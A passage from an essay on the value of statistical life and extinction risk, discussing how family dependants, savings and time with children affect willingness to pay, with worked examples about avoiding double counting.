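Cropper and Sussman (1988), in *Families and the Economics of Risks to Life*, modelled a man who supports a wife and two children. If he dies, his family loses what he would have earned beyond his own consumption, so part of what he would pay for his own safety is to protect them from that loss. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each provide $35,000 a year to dependants for another twenty years. Ignoring interest, $700,000 of each person's $10 million is then for support that nobody would need after extinction. Removing it reduces the cost of each percentage point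 of risk from $300,000 to $279,000 and raises their joint limit from 1.1% to 1.18%.

Savings and life insurance have the opposite effect on a parent's VSL, because ordinary death is less bad for a parent who knows that the family will have something to live on. By comparing the model with the benefits that survivors receive, Cropper and Sussman estimated that the man values his family's consumption after his death about 75% as much as he does during his life. Extinction would remove this comfort, so a parent's VSL can understate what the parent would pay to prevent extinction. But the missing amount is mostly the family's own loss, which is already counted in a sum that includes the family's private values.

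These two effects do not explain why married people seem to value their own safety more than single people do. Cropper and Sussman's model initially predicted that, between the ages of 30 and 70, a married man would pay less than 75% of what a similar single man would pay. But Jones-Lee had told them of a survey in which married people offered 7–28% more than single people. Cropper and Sussman matched the survey by adding a value for having a family, separate from the family's consumption. This value made up about 40% of the married man's willingness to pay between the ages of 25 and 40, and 53% at age 60. These percentages are only a rough guide because they come from fitting the model to one survey.

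*The effect of children on adult demands for health-risk reductions* provides more direct evidence that families affect these values. It finds that younger parents would pay more than other people their age to reduce their own health risks. That could be because they worry about leaving their children without support, or because they want to share more of their children's lives. For extinction, worry about surviving children should be subtracted from the VSL, but the value of time with a child should stay, because a parent who dies in a catastrophe loses that time as much as one who dies in an accident.

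The value a parent places on years with their child should stay in the parent's VSL, but it can cause another double count. Suppose a mother would pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of her own death, including $40,000 for the years she expects to spend with her daughter. She would also pay $50,000 to remove a 1% risk of her daughter's death, including $40,000 for the same years together. If both died, they would lose those years only once. She should therefore pay $110,000, not $150,000, to remove a 1% risk that both die, even if her concern for her daughter is purely safety-focused and so counts in full.
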